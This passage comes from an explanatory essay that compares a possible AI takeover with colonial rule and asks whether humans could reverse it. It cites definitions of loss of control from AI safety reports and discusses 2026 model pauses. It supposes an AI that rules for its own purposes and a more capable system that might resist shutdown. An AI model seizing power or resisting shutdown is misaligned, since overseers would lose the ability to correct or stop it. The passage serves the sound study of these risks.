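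Speed could sometimes work against the ruler. Finnveden and colleagues expect faster thinking to speed up wars and shifts of power as well, so rival AI systems might come into conflict sooner than human empires did. But they think this turmoil would give whoever was in charge a strong motive to invest early in stability. The first investments might secure only a few decades of it, and later ones could extend that to centuries. A people's chance of outlasting such a ruler would shrink over time, whereas a colony's chance of independence hardly changed with its age.

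The third difference is that an AI that had taken over the world would have no metropole, meaning no home country to return to and no separate public that could recall it. British officials in India could sail home, and most French settlers left Algeria for France. Colonized people could also press their case in the politics of the metropole.

The Mamluks of Egypt are a closer precedent in this respect. They were slave soldiers whom the sultans bought abroad as boys and trained to be loyal. In 1250 they killed the sultan and took power. They had no home government that could order them to leave, and they ruled until 1517, when the Ottomans conquered Egypt and replaced them as its foreign rulers.

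If people used AI to rule other people, much of what ended colonial rule might still apply, at least while the ruling group kept control of its AI systems. That group would be a kind of metropole, and its voters, officials or shareholders could in principle decide to end its rule. An AI that ruled for its own purposes might leave for space if it found more to gain there, but humans would have little say in the decision.

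### Whether people can still reverse course

Experts on AI safety now distinguish between losing control that people could recover and losing control that they could not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as when AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the report, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

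The definition in the previous year's edition, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), instead referred to "no clear path to regaining control". Most Africans under colonial rule in 1939 had no clear path to independence, yet many were independent within about twenty years. The new wording is about how hard recovery would be, whether or not anyone can see how to achieve it. Algeria's independence, after a war of nearly eight years that killed hundreds of thousands of people, would count as "extremely costly".

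*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its incident response plans on the difference between the two categories. It notes that the impossible cases would not always end in extinction and could range from dystopia to the "complete marginalization of humanity", but that each would be locked in indefinitely. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps the older wording about having no clear path. It includes cases where people passively hand over control as well as those where AI systems actively undermine it, so it covers the gradual loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

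The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says a loss of control would require AI systems to have abilities that could seriously undermine human control, a tendency to use them in harmful ways, and a setting that gave them the opportunity. It says experts disagree about how likely and how severe such scenarios are. The *Singapore Consensus* says the current evidence is about particular abilities and does not show that existing systems could cause a full loss of control.

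Events in 2026 suggest that developers can still stop work on a model. OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had paused some work on their most capable models for safety reasons, and OpenAI reportedly shelved a model it had planned to release in October. The companies owned the machines, their staff could shut down a training run, and they lost mainly time and revenue. None of the AI systems controlled the territory, money or armed force it would have needed to prevent the decision.

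That evidence shows that people can halt AI they still control. It does not show that they could regain control after losing it, or that they could halt a far more capable system, which might be able to resist a shutdown. Governments might also be unwilling to attempt a shutdown if their economies and armies had come to depend on AI. A company that pauses voluntarily can start again, and its competitors may never have stopped.

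Colonial governments sometimes paused too. In 1862 Britain turned down an offer to take over Fiji, partly because of the expense. It annexed the islands in 1874, and they became independent in 1970.
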